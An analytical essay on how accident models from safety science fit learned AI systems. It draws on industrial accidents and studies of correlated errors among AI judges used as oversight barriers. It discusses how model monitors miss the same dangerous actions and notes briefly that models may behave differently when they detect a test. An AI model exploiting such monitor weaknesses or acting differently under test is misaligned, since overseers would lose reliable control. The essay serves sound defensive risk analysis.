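# How well accident models built for physical systems fit learned AI systems

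## Accident models and what they take for granted about a system

Safety science studies how accidents happen in engineered systems and how people can prevent them. It developed around factories, aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and it provides methods for analysing a system before an accident or investigating one afterwards. Some researchers and companies now apply these methods to machine learning systems, but opinions differ on whether the methods suit them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too alien for traditional safety concepts to work on it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also see a use for established risk management, but they point out that most AI standards predate general-purpose systems, which in their view raise new kinds of problems. Much of this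 disagreement is about the assumptions that the methods take from their underlying accident models.

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen, and analysts build their methods on it. People who use a method often do not notice the model behind it. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) explain in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that the model's assumptions shape the steps of the analysis and therefore the results.

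An American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Nobody disputes that the pilot asked for clearance to fly the Rozo approach and later typed R into the flight management computer. The computer used R for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists seven ways to explain how the request led to the keystroke. Among them, the crew skipped a cross-check, the printed chart labelled Rozo as R but the computer did not, and the display did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline also had not warned its pilots about duplicate identifiers, and no worldwide standard governed navigation databases. Any one of the seven is a logically sufficient explanation, so an investigator who believes that accidents start with an operator's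 mistake can stop at the crew and consider the investigation complete.

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009) and came to a similar view. They argue that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model in its manual, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix. The text of manuals is weaker evidence than a trial in which teams with different models investigate the same accident, but the Cali list makes the mechanism easy to believe.

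### Four terms from one accident

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room, and three alarms depended on its reading. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The displayed level stayed flat while the tank kept filling, so none of the alarms could sound. An independent switch, set higher up, should then have shut the incoming pipelines, but it did not respond either. By 05:37 petrol had begun to spill from vents in the roof. A vapour cloud spread through the windless air to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, probably ignited by a spark from the firewater pump as it started. These details come from *Buncefield* (2011), a report that the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major-hazard sites, published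 after the criminal trials ended.

A *loss* is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The Buncefield accident caused several losses. More than 40 people were injured, over 20 fuel tanks caught fire, and firefighting chemicals got into an aquifer that supplies drinking water. Nobody died, but the regulators thought the human toll might have been worse if the accident had happened at a busier time instead of early on a Sunday.

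A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Here the hazard was petrol outside its tank. The still air and the spark were conditions in the system's surroundings, and on a windier night the same overflow might have led only to an expensive clean-up. In their handbook for hazard analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) separate hazards from surrounding conditions in this way because engineers can control whether a plant releases something dangerous, but not the wind.

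A *component failure* occurs when a part does not do what its specification says. The gauge, which had stuck 14 times since the end of August, is a clear case. The switch is less clear. It had a test lever that a padlock was supposed to hold level in normal use, and if the lever dropped, the switch stopped working as a high-level alarm. The supplier never explained this, and the contractor's staff left the padlock off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. With the lever down, the switch behaved as designed, so whether it "failed" depends on which specification is applied. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) makes the general point that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, because any behaviour is then acceptable.

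Hazards can also arise without any failure. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington State that came to a standstill because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Every part worked, but the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the cars could not be driven ashore. Leveson (2020) notes in *Safety III* that a part can also fail without contributing to any hazard.

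A *barrier* is a safeguard meant to stop a sequence of events before it causes a loss. The barriers for Tank 912 were its alarms and switch, then a retaining wall (a bund) around the tank, then drains and catchment areas. The bund leaked at its joints. The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected the button, and several supervisors did not know that.

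### The families of accident model

The oldest family of accident models treats an accident as a chain of events. Writing about industrial injuries in 1931, Heinrich described the chain as five dominoes: a worker's ancestry and social environment, the worker's own fault, an unsafe act together with a physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing one domino keeps those after it from falling. Heinrich preferred to remove the unsafe act, and he blamed such acts for 88% of accidents, but the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Theory of Accident Causes* (2011) notes that he gave no data for the theory.

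In 1990 the psychologist James Reason replaced the dominoes with slices of Swiss cheese, each a barrier with holes in it. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes the holes as continually opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and others come from latent conditions further back in the system. At Buncefield, the lever left unsecured after a test would count as an active failure. The lack of a proper fault log would be a latent condition, and it opened holes in two slices because it hid the state of both the gauge and the switch.

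Leveson and Thomas regard Heinrich's domino model and Reason's Swiss cheese model as essentially the same. Both models do trace causation in a line from origin to injury, but the comparison overlooks a difference that Wong and Pawlicki stress. Heinrich looked mainly at the worker, while Reason sent investigators to look at management. Kroll and colleagues add that the Swiss cheese model assumes random failure. This seems accurate for how the holes line up, but less so for the holes themselves, many of which Reason traced to people's decisions.

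In a fault tree, the analyst still describes a chain of events but builds it backwards,
starting with the unwanted event at the top. The analyst then works out which combinations of events could produce it and joins them with AND and OR. For Tank 912, the top event would be an overflow, and the events below it would include "level alarms do not sound" AND "switch does not trip". Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the technique in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made it part of *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which analysts assign a probability to each basic event and use these to calculate the probability of the top event.

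The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any such list of combinations could be complete. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued that some systems are so intricate and tightly connected that small problems will combine in ways no one foresaw. He called the result a *system accident* and considered it normal in such systems. Leveson and Dulac (2009) count his theory as one of two prominent sociological schools of thought on safety.

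In Leveson's own model, STAMP (2004), losses result from inadequate control and can occur without any part failing. Safety depends on people, software and institutions having an accurate picture of what they control and issuing the right commands. An analyst using this model would spend little time on the stuck gauge and much more on the supervisors, who had no direct reading of the flow in two of the three pipelines that fed their site. Nobody told them when the flow in one of these pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

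Resilience engineering took shape in the same decade around Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others. Its central claim is that accidents and successes both come from the everyday adjustments people make to get work done, so analysts should study ordinary work as well as breakdowns. Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher, argued for a related reason in *Why we need new accident models* (2004) that the field should leave mechanical metaphors behind. Otherwise very safe systems can *drift* into failure, and models that explain accidents by broken parts capture drift poorly. Buncefield illustrates these ideas too. When the gauge stuck, supervisors sometimes raised it to its highest position and let it settle again. They also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. These habits kept the depot running, but the quick fixes for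 the gauge also helped keep managers from seeing its record of sticking.

The last two families disagree about whether systems can be decomposed, that is, taken apart for study, which matters for AI. Hollnagel holds that systems made of people and technology no longer can be. Leveson answers in *Safety III* that engineers can take such systems apart because they create them by putting components together. She argues, however, that the safety of the whole is not the sum of the safety of its components, because safety arises from how the components interact. Her argument is the stronger one for designed hardware, but it is less clear what the components of a learned system are, since no one put them together by hand.

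### How a learned system is made

A *learned system* is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, without a designer writing that behaviour out. Developers begin by collecting examples, such as labelled photographs of roads or a very large body of text. They choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, the *weights*, and a score E that measures how far the function's output is from the one they want. A training program then repeats a single step an enormous number of times. It runs some examples through the function, computes E, and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it:

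w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the size of the step and ∂E/∂w is how steeply the score changes with that weight. Machine-learning texts call E the "loss", which is unrelated to a loss in the safety sense. For a large language model, E at first measures how badly the function predicts the next piece of text. Later training rewards answers that human raters prefer or automatic checks score highly. When the developers are satisfied, they stop changing the weights and release the model.

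The weights produce output only when someone supplies a *prompt*, the text that the model receives at the time of use. A prompt can include standing instructions from a developer, a user's request and documents. The same weights can produce tax advice or a sonnet, depending on the prompt. The software usually also picks at random among likely continuations, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A *general-purpose model* is a learned model that its developer releases for an open-ended range of tasks. It becomes an *AI agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service, so that it takes actions over many steps, with the result of each action added to the prompt for the next.

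A learned system differs from a pump, whose shape, materials and motor an engineer chooses to meet a stated flow and pressure. The engineer can say from the drawings what each part is for. Written software is closer to a learned system because it has far too many states to test, which Leveson treats as the reason older safety methods were already in trouble before machine learning arrived. But a programmer wrote every line for a purpose, and when something goes wrong a reviewer can usually find the line responsible, or find that a requirement was missing. A learned system has no such line, because its developers chose only the data, the function and the score, and the training process produced the numbers. A good score does not rule out particular outputs either. Dobbe (2022) observes in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that optimising the score may make unsafe behaviour less likely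 but will never guarantee its absence.

The model is only one part of an AI system. Kroll and colleagues also include the data pipelines, the user interfaces, the people who review and approve releases, and the incentives those people work under. They warn against drawing a large model as a single box on a diagram, because the box hides a vast number of components, inputs and human judgements.

### Five assumptions

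The Buncefield investigators could explain the accident down to the position of a lever because the depot had certain properties, most of which accident models take for granted.

1. *The design is fixed and open to analysis.* The switch had a drawing, and the drawing showed that the lever's lowest position served no purpose on that tank. After the accident the manufacturer added a pin to keep the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

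2. *Analysts know what the system can do and the conditions it will meet.* Risk standards ask an organisation to state a system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. Physical plants do not satisfy this perfectly. The regulators judged the Buncefield explosion far more severe than anyone could reasonably have expected from the knowledge of the time.

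3. *Behaviour is repeatable.* A part tested on the bench should act the same way in the plant, and its past record should be a guide to its future. Leveson and Thomas name the bench half of this among the conditions for analysing a system piece by piece. They add that anyone who wants to calculate with failures must take them to be *stochastic*, meaning that they follow a probability distribution even though no one can predict the single case. Software and human beings, in their judgement, do not meet that condition.

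4. *Faults do not aim at harm.* Every member of the Buncefield control-room staff could change any setting on the gauge system, alarm levels included. The investigators found no sign that this played any part. The weakness stayed harmless because nobody tried to exploit it.

5. *Parts do not act against their controllers.* Kroll and colleagues state the human version as a rule for investigators, who should generally assume that the people running a system act in good faith and want to avoid failure. For equipment the assumption hardly needs stating, since a stuck gauge misleads a supervisor but has no purpose in doing so.

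The five families lean on these assumptions to different degrees.

| Assumption | Event chains | Fault trees and risk assessment | Perrow | Leveson's control view | Resilience engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design, open to analysis | In part | Yes | In part | In part | No |
| Known capabilities and conditions | Yes | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Repeatable behaviour | In part | Yes | No | In part | No |
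| Faults that do not aim at harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Parts that do not act against their controllers | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |

Fault trees need all five assumptions, because the probability calculated for the top event depends on the list of events beneath it and the probabilities assigned to them. Event chains require less precision, but designers still have to foresee the path that a barrier is meant to block. Perrow needs to know enough about a plant's design to judge how intricate and tightly connected it is, and he expects surprises even then. Resilience engineers start from variation in daily work, so they don't need a fixed design or parts that behave consistently. But they do assume that the people adjusting their work are trying to get the job done.

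The entries for the control view are the most open to argument. Analysts must be able to draw who controls what and list the commands, but they need not know how each box in the diagram works inside. The model does not require faults to be random, so Leveson and Thomas extend it to security as well as safety. It also has some room for parts with their own aims. In Leveson and Thomas's example, airlines left to themselves would each choose the times and routes that suited them best, causing chaos at the busiest airports, so an air traffic controller keeps the aircraft apart. The controller relies on feedback, and the example assumes that the positions the aircraft report are true.

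## Failure probabilities and independent barriers when behaviour is learned

Fault trees need all five assumptions, so they probably fit learned systems worse than any other method does. How poor the fit is depends on where the probabilities in the tree come from and whether the barriers fail independently.

### From a list of failures to a probability

Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. The managers worry that the agent will delete the live customer database, so they add three barriers. A rule filter blocks commands that match a list of dangerous patterns. A second language model, the judge, reads each remaining command and approves or rejects it. An employee then confirms each command the judge approves.

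In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail, how each failure would affect the whole system, and how anyone would notice it. In a common version, the analyst scores every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. If "judge approves a destructive command" scores 9, 3 and 7, the product is 189, and fixing it takes priority over fixing a failure with a product of 60. The product only ranks failures and doesn't estimate how often the company will lose its database. FMEA also takes failures one at a time, which suits this system badly because a deletion requires all three barriers to fail on the same command.

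Fault trees handle such combinations. Where all of several basic events must happen (AND), the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the events are independent. Where any one of them is enough (OR), the answer is one minus the chance that none happens, which for rare events is roughly the sum. Say the employee approves 6 destructive commands in 1,000 without reading them and misunderstands another 4. Joined by OR, these make the employee miss about 1 in 100. Say the filter and the judge also miss 1 in 100 each. The three misses are joined by AND:

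0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

One destructive command in a million gets through. If the agent issues 1,000 such commands a year, the company should lose its database about once in a thousand years. The analyst also gets a list of the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the loss.

### One cause, several barriers

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. A *common cause* is one condition that defeats several barriers together. At Buncefield, one stuck gauge kept three alarms from sounding. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes another case. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged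 one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent detonation.

Reliability engineers allow for common causes with the *beta factor*, β. In its simplest form, β is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that defeats all the others too. If each barrier fails with probability p, three barriers fail together with a probability of about

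βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000007. The total is about one in a thousand, so the company now loses its database about once a year. A fourth barrier with the same β would make almost no difference, because the first term does not depend on the number of barriers. A barrier that fails for different reasons would help more.

### Why models miss the same cases

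If the judge is a copy of the agent's model, it shares any mistaken association the agent learned in training, for example that any database with "old" in its name is disposable. Random sampling will sometimes make the two differ, but their underlying tendencies are identical. They may also read the same instructions, so one misleading sentence can cause the same error in both.

Using another developer's model removes some of these shared causes, but perhaps fewer than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt shared base models and evaluate against shared tests.

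*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors. A company that upgrades both its agent and its judge may therefore lower p and raise β at the same time.

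Some of this agreement could come from the questions, since certain wrong answers tempt almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models in a set of 38 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and still found agreement above chance. To find a way of choosing models that fail differently, they also measured how similar two models' writing is by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses the two together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore help, though even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance.

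Answering exam questions is quite different from supervising an agent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested something closer to supervision by running a rule filter and four model judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560. If they had failed independently, they would have shared about 6 misses. They shared 29, so when one judge missed a dangerous action, the other also missed it about half the time. That is much worse than the β of 0.1 in the example above.

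Pairing a judge with the rule filter worked better. The filter alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, but the filter and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% given by multiplying their separate miss rates. Yang also converts each combination into the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. If referring an action to a human does not count as stopping it, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, and the filter plus one judge to about two. Adding a judge from another developer had no clear advantage over using judges from the same one.

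Independence is of limited use if a barrier is weak. The filter missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that its rules did not target. A real attacker would also adapt their actions to get past the barriers, which nobody in the experiment did.

Shared training is not the only possible reason for the overlap. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately produced versions of a program failed together, although people had written them. Difficult cases are enough to cause this. Suppose that nine commands in ten are easy and no judge misses them, while each judge independently misses half of the rest. Each judge then misses 5% of all commands, and multiplying those rates gives a 0.25% chance that two judges both miss a command. But both will miss a quarter of the difficult tenth, or 2.5% of all commands, which is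 ten times as much. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty, since the estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method and the scoring. If the cases are hard for language models in general, replacing one model with another will not lower β much, but using a different kind of check might.

Giving reviewers different evidence may also help. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports a simulation of three reviewers who decide by majority vote. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. The rate was 96.8% when only the model labels were changed, and 6.7% when the reviewers had separate paths to the evidence. The simulation has the shared fault built in, so these figures illustrate the reasoning but do not measure any real model.

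Redundancy can still help when errors overlap. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to calling a model unsafe for laboratories because it spots fewer than 70% of hazards. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the model misses 30%, the two together miss only 6%. That calculation assumes their errors are independent. If the model missed every hazard the researcher missed, they would still miss 20% together. Radpour accepts that errors become correlated when people defer to a model, but cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment with programs written by AI agents in which majority voting among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

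These gains are real, but nobody could have calculated them from the error rates of the separate parts. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules to the filter, the filter's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

### Failure rates that change

Fault trees were designed for parts that fail at random, such as a valve that sticks once in 100 demands. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model because its failure rate can change with the wording of a request or the version of the model that answers it.

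*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models handle tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when success required correct answers across repeated tries and variants. They could solve every family when given several tries, so they did not lack the ability. The percentages should not go into a fault tree for everyday work, because the test consists of prompts that at least one model had already failed. They do show that a single-try score can hide considerable inconsistency.

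Wording and layout matter as well. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares 15 models on 2,365 easy questions under 32 configurations, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The reliability of a single configuration as a guide to which questions a model found hard never exceeded 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several of these models were very small, and leading models may be more stable, but even within this group accurate models were not always stable.

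A supplier can also change the model without the user noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges and sent the actions in 112 batches. An older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of those batches, and in 36 of the 50 only one field in the log showed the change. The number of misses can differ greatly between versions. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Even Opus 4.8 missed 72 in one run and 48 in another, with the batches and instructions arranged differently. The overlap between misses was more consistent. In every run, judges tended to miss the same cases as other judges, but the rule filter's misses did not tend to overlap with theirs. An engineer could therefore have some confidence in the choice of barriers but very little in the failure probability assigned to each one.

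### How much a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred clean trials show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean trials. In one of Yang's sets, the rule filter and a judge never missed the same action in 129 dangerous cases, but the rule still allows a joint miss rate of up to 2.3%.

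Aircraft must meet much stricter targets. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure at about one per billion flight hours, which would take around 115,000 years to confirm by testing one aircraft. Aviation engineers don't need such a long test because they also examine the design. With no other information, n hours without failure give only about an even chance of another n. If engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, the same n hours can support a prediction of about 10n more without failure. They can then start with a small fleet and extend the prediction as it flies more hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers cannot yet understand learned components well enough to do this, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from testing.

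The 3/n rule also requires testers to draw trials at random from the conditions the system will meet in use, and to be able to tell a failure from a success. For a general-purpose model, nobody has a list of those conditions. Yang's rule filter missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two of the test sets and 53% in the third, so an estimate based on the first two would have been far too low for the third. The 3/n rule also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

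### Risk assessment without failure data

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept many of these difficulties. Engineers can assess a power grid by mapping its generators, lines and breakers and combining their known failure rates. A neural network does not divide into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in ways that no analyst mapped. The paper therefore keeps the systematic search for scenarios but does not use component failure rates.

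In PRA for AI, assessors begin with a list of hazards, which *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* arranges by the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the world, and the people and things it might harm. They trace pathways from the system to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They then place each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, each typically an order of magnitude wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Test results inform the estimates, but where no failure history exists, the estimates depend on the assessors' judgement.

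*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the classical tools. It proposes using fault trees and FMEA to build scenarios, and structured questioning of experts to estimate the probabilities. Each expert's estimates are checked against known answers. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, can then represent the links between steps. The paper criticises developers for stopping at capability scores. A model's skill at writing malicious code is one input to the risk, which also depends on who uses the model, against which target, and with what result. The paper also finds that published estimates often neglect dependencies between events, which is the common-cause problem on a larger scale.

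Experts get little feedback on catastrophes that have never happened, so being well calibrated on other questions may not carry over to these. The width of the bands is also a problem, because if a pathway has three steps and each probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, the product can be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Such an estimate may still help a developer compare pathways or find an assumption worth testing. It provides much weaker support for one use that Touzet and colleagues suggest, in which regulators compare the results with a fixed limit on acceptable risk.

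Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Such guarantees could reduce reliance on the estimates, and they want research into AI models that can provide them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for guaranteed-safe AI speculative, and would place the guarantee outside the model.

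### A simple guard around the model

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest treating the learned component as untrusted and pairing it with a *guard*, a simpler component that checks its behaviour during operation and intervenes when necessary. The strongest guards contain no machine learning, so engineers can verify them in the usual way. For example, an AI system might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays inside permitted airspace, and conventional guidance takes over if it strays. The safety claim then depends on the guard, and the model's failure rate mainly affects how often the guard has to act.

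This also leaves a role for barriers that nobody can fully trust. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a limitation system that moves the reactor back towards safe conditions, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system needs to meet the highest standard, but the limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer. For the company with the server agent, a model judge could act like the limitation system. The guard could be a permission system that blocks every deletion on the live database. Unlike Yang's rule filter, it would not need to identify which deletions are dangerous, but an employee would have to carry out the legitimate ones.

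Guards are harder to build when they need to interpret their surroundings. A guard in a self-driving car can calculate whether a manoeuvre leaves enough room for a pedestrian only if the car has detected the pedestrian correctly. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona fatally struck a woman who was walking with a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown" at different times, and it never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the same labels would have had the same problem. Emergency braking triggered by a simple sensor avoids some of this problem, but forward collisions are not the only hazard, and sudden braking is not always the right response. A second learned perception system may help, but Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two such systems fail independently, because that would again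 take an impossible amount of testing.

The first difficulty with a general-purpose model is deciding what the guard should check. The developer of a medical advice service can block requests for chemical weapons instructions because the service's specific function never requires answering them. For the underlying model, an analyst would have to consider every function that someone might ask of it and every setting in which they might use it. A simple program can verify that a payment is below a limit or that a file still exists, but not that a page of legal advice is sound.

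Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a guard's checks and interventions both add complexity and may introduce new hazards. In a self-driving car, for example, the main system may find a manoeuvre that is safe and efficient but would set off the emergency brake. It therefore has to predict whether a manoeuvre will set off the brake, and sometimes choose a worse one to avoid this.

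## Perrow's theory of normal accidents and groups of AI agents

Barriers that fail for different reasons protect against accidents that someone has foreseen. Perrow was interested in accidents that no one has foreseen, such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article, attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours in had not seen what was wrong.

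### Complexity and coupling

*Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. It tends to be high where parts sit close together, where feedback loops connect them, and where operators must infer the system's state from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has links of this kind. Perrow calls systems without such links *linear*. In an assembly line, for example, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

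*Tight coupling* means there is little slack between parts. Steps follow a fixed order and cannot wait, there is only one way to reach the goal, and spare parts or buffers exist only where a designer provided them. Perrow charted technologies by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
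| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities |

Engineers can understand why a dam is failing but may be unable to stop the failure. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in some systems. No design, part, procedure or operator is perfect, so small failures keep occurring. In a complex system, two or more will occasionally combine in a way that no one anticipated. The safeguards do not stop the combined failures, and the operators cannot make sense of what they see. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands what is happening.

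Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Perrow points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Reorganising the staff is also difficult, because tight coupling requires central control and complexity requires local discretion. Only people at the top can see the whole system, but only those close to the equipment can understand an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to have both kinds of control. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems in the top right of the chart if an accident there could be catastrophic.

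Perrow did not think that normal accidents were common. He attributed most accidents, including the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters, to preventable component failures.

### Where AI belongs on the chart

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, matches Perrow's complexity to the opacity of machine learning. When a learned system goes wrong, operators may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data, a hostile input or somewhere else. They may not even recognise a near miss, and so lose a chance to learn from it. Maas matches tight coupling to speed and networking, as in high-frequency trading or cyber operations, where errors can spread before a human supervisor reacts. Competition makes this worse by rewarding speed and early release. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences is less tightly coupled, because its output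 passes through a slow human institution before it has any effect.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, agree with Maas about complexity. Older translation software worked in separate steps whose results engineers could check, whereas a single neural network has no such checkpoints. They disagree with Maas about coupling. They placed the AI of the time in the loosely coupled half of Perrow's chart because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected future systems to be more tightly coupled. Maas considers how tightly an AI system is coupled to its surroundings, while Bianchi and colleagues consider how tightly models are coupled to each other.

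Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's. One is *incompleteness*, meaning that models work only up to some level of accuracy and often do worse on unfamiliar data. The other is *availability*, meaning that almost anyone can run a model, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. Availability changes what it means to call an accident "inevitable". A system with any yearly accident probability p above zero will almost certainly have an accident eventually, but perhaps only after a very long time. If p is one in 10,000, a plant that runs for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of an accident, which is too low to call one inevitable. But if 10,000 companies each run an AI system with the same p, and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one company has an accident in a given year is 63%.

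Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn Perrow's chart into a scoring table. An analyst rates coupling and complexity on three levels each, then reads the risk of a system accident from the table. The movement of a Roomba vacuum cleaner is rated medium on both, which gives a medium risk. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, gets the highest rating on both and a "catastrophic" risk. Where the risk is medium or above, Williams and Yampolskiy advise simplifying the system around the AI component and centralising its control. Tay's failure is a poor test of the theory because users deliberately manipulated the chatbot into producing hate speech.

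### A team with one task

Developers now routinely connect agents to each other, so researchers can test whether groups go wrong in ways that a single agent does not. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

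In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided the job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent, and the coders had no direct contact with each other. All nine agents used the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

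Part of this pattern reversed in a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer could not have predicted either task's result from the other's, or from tests of a single agent.

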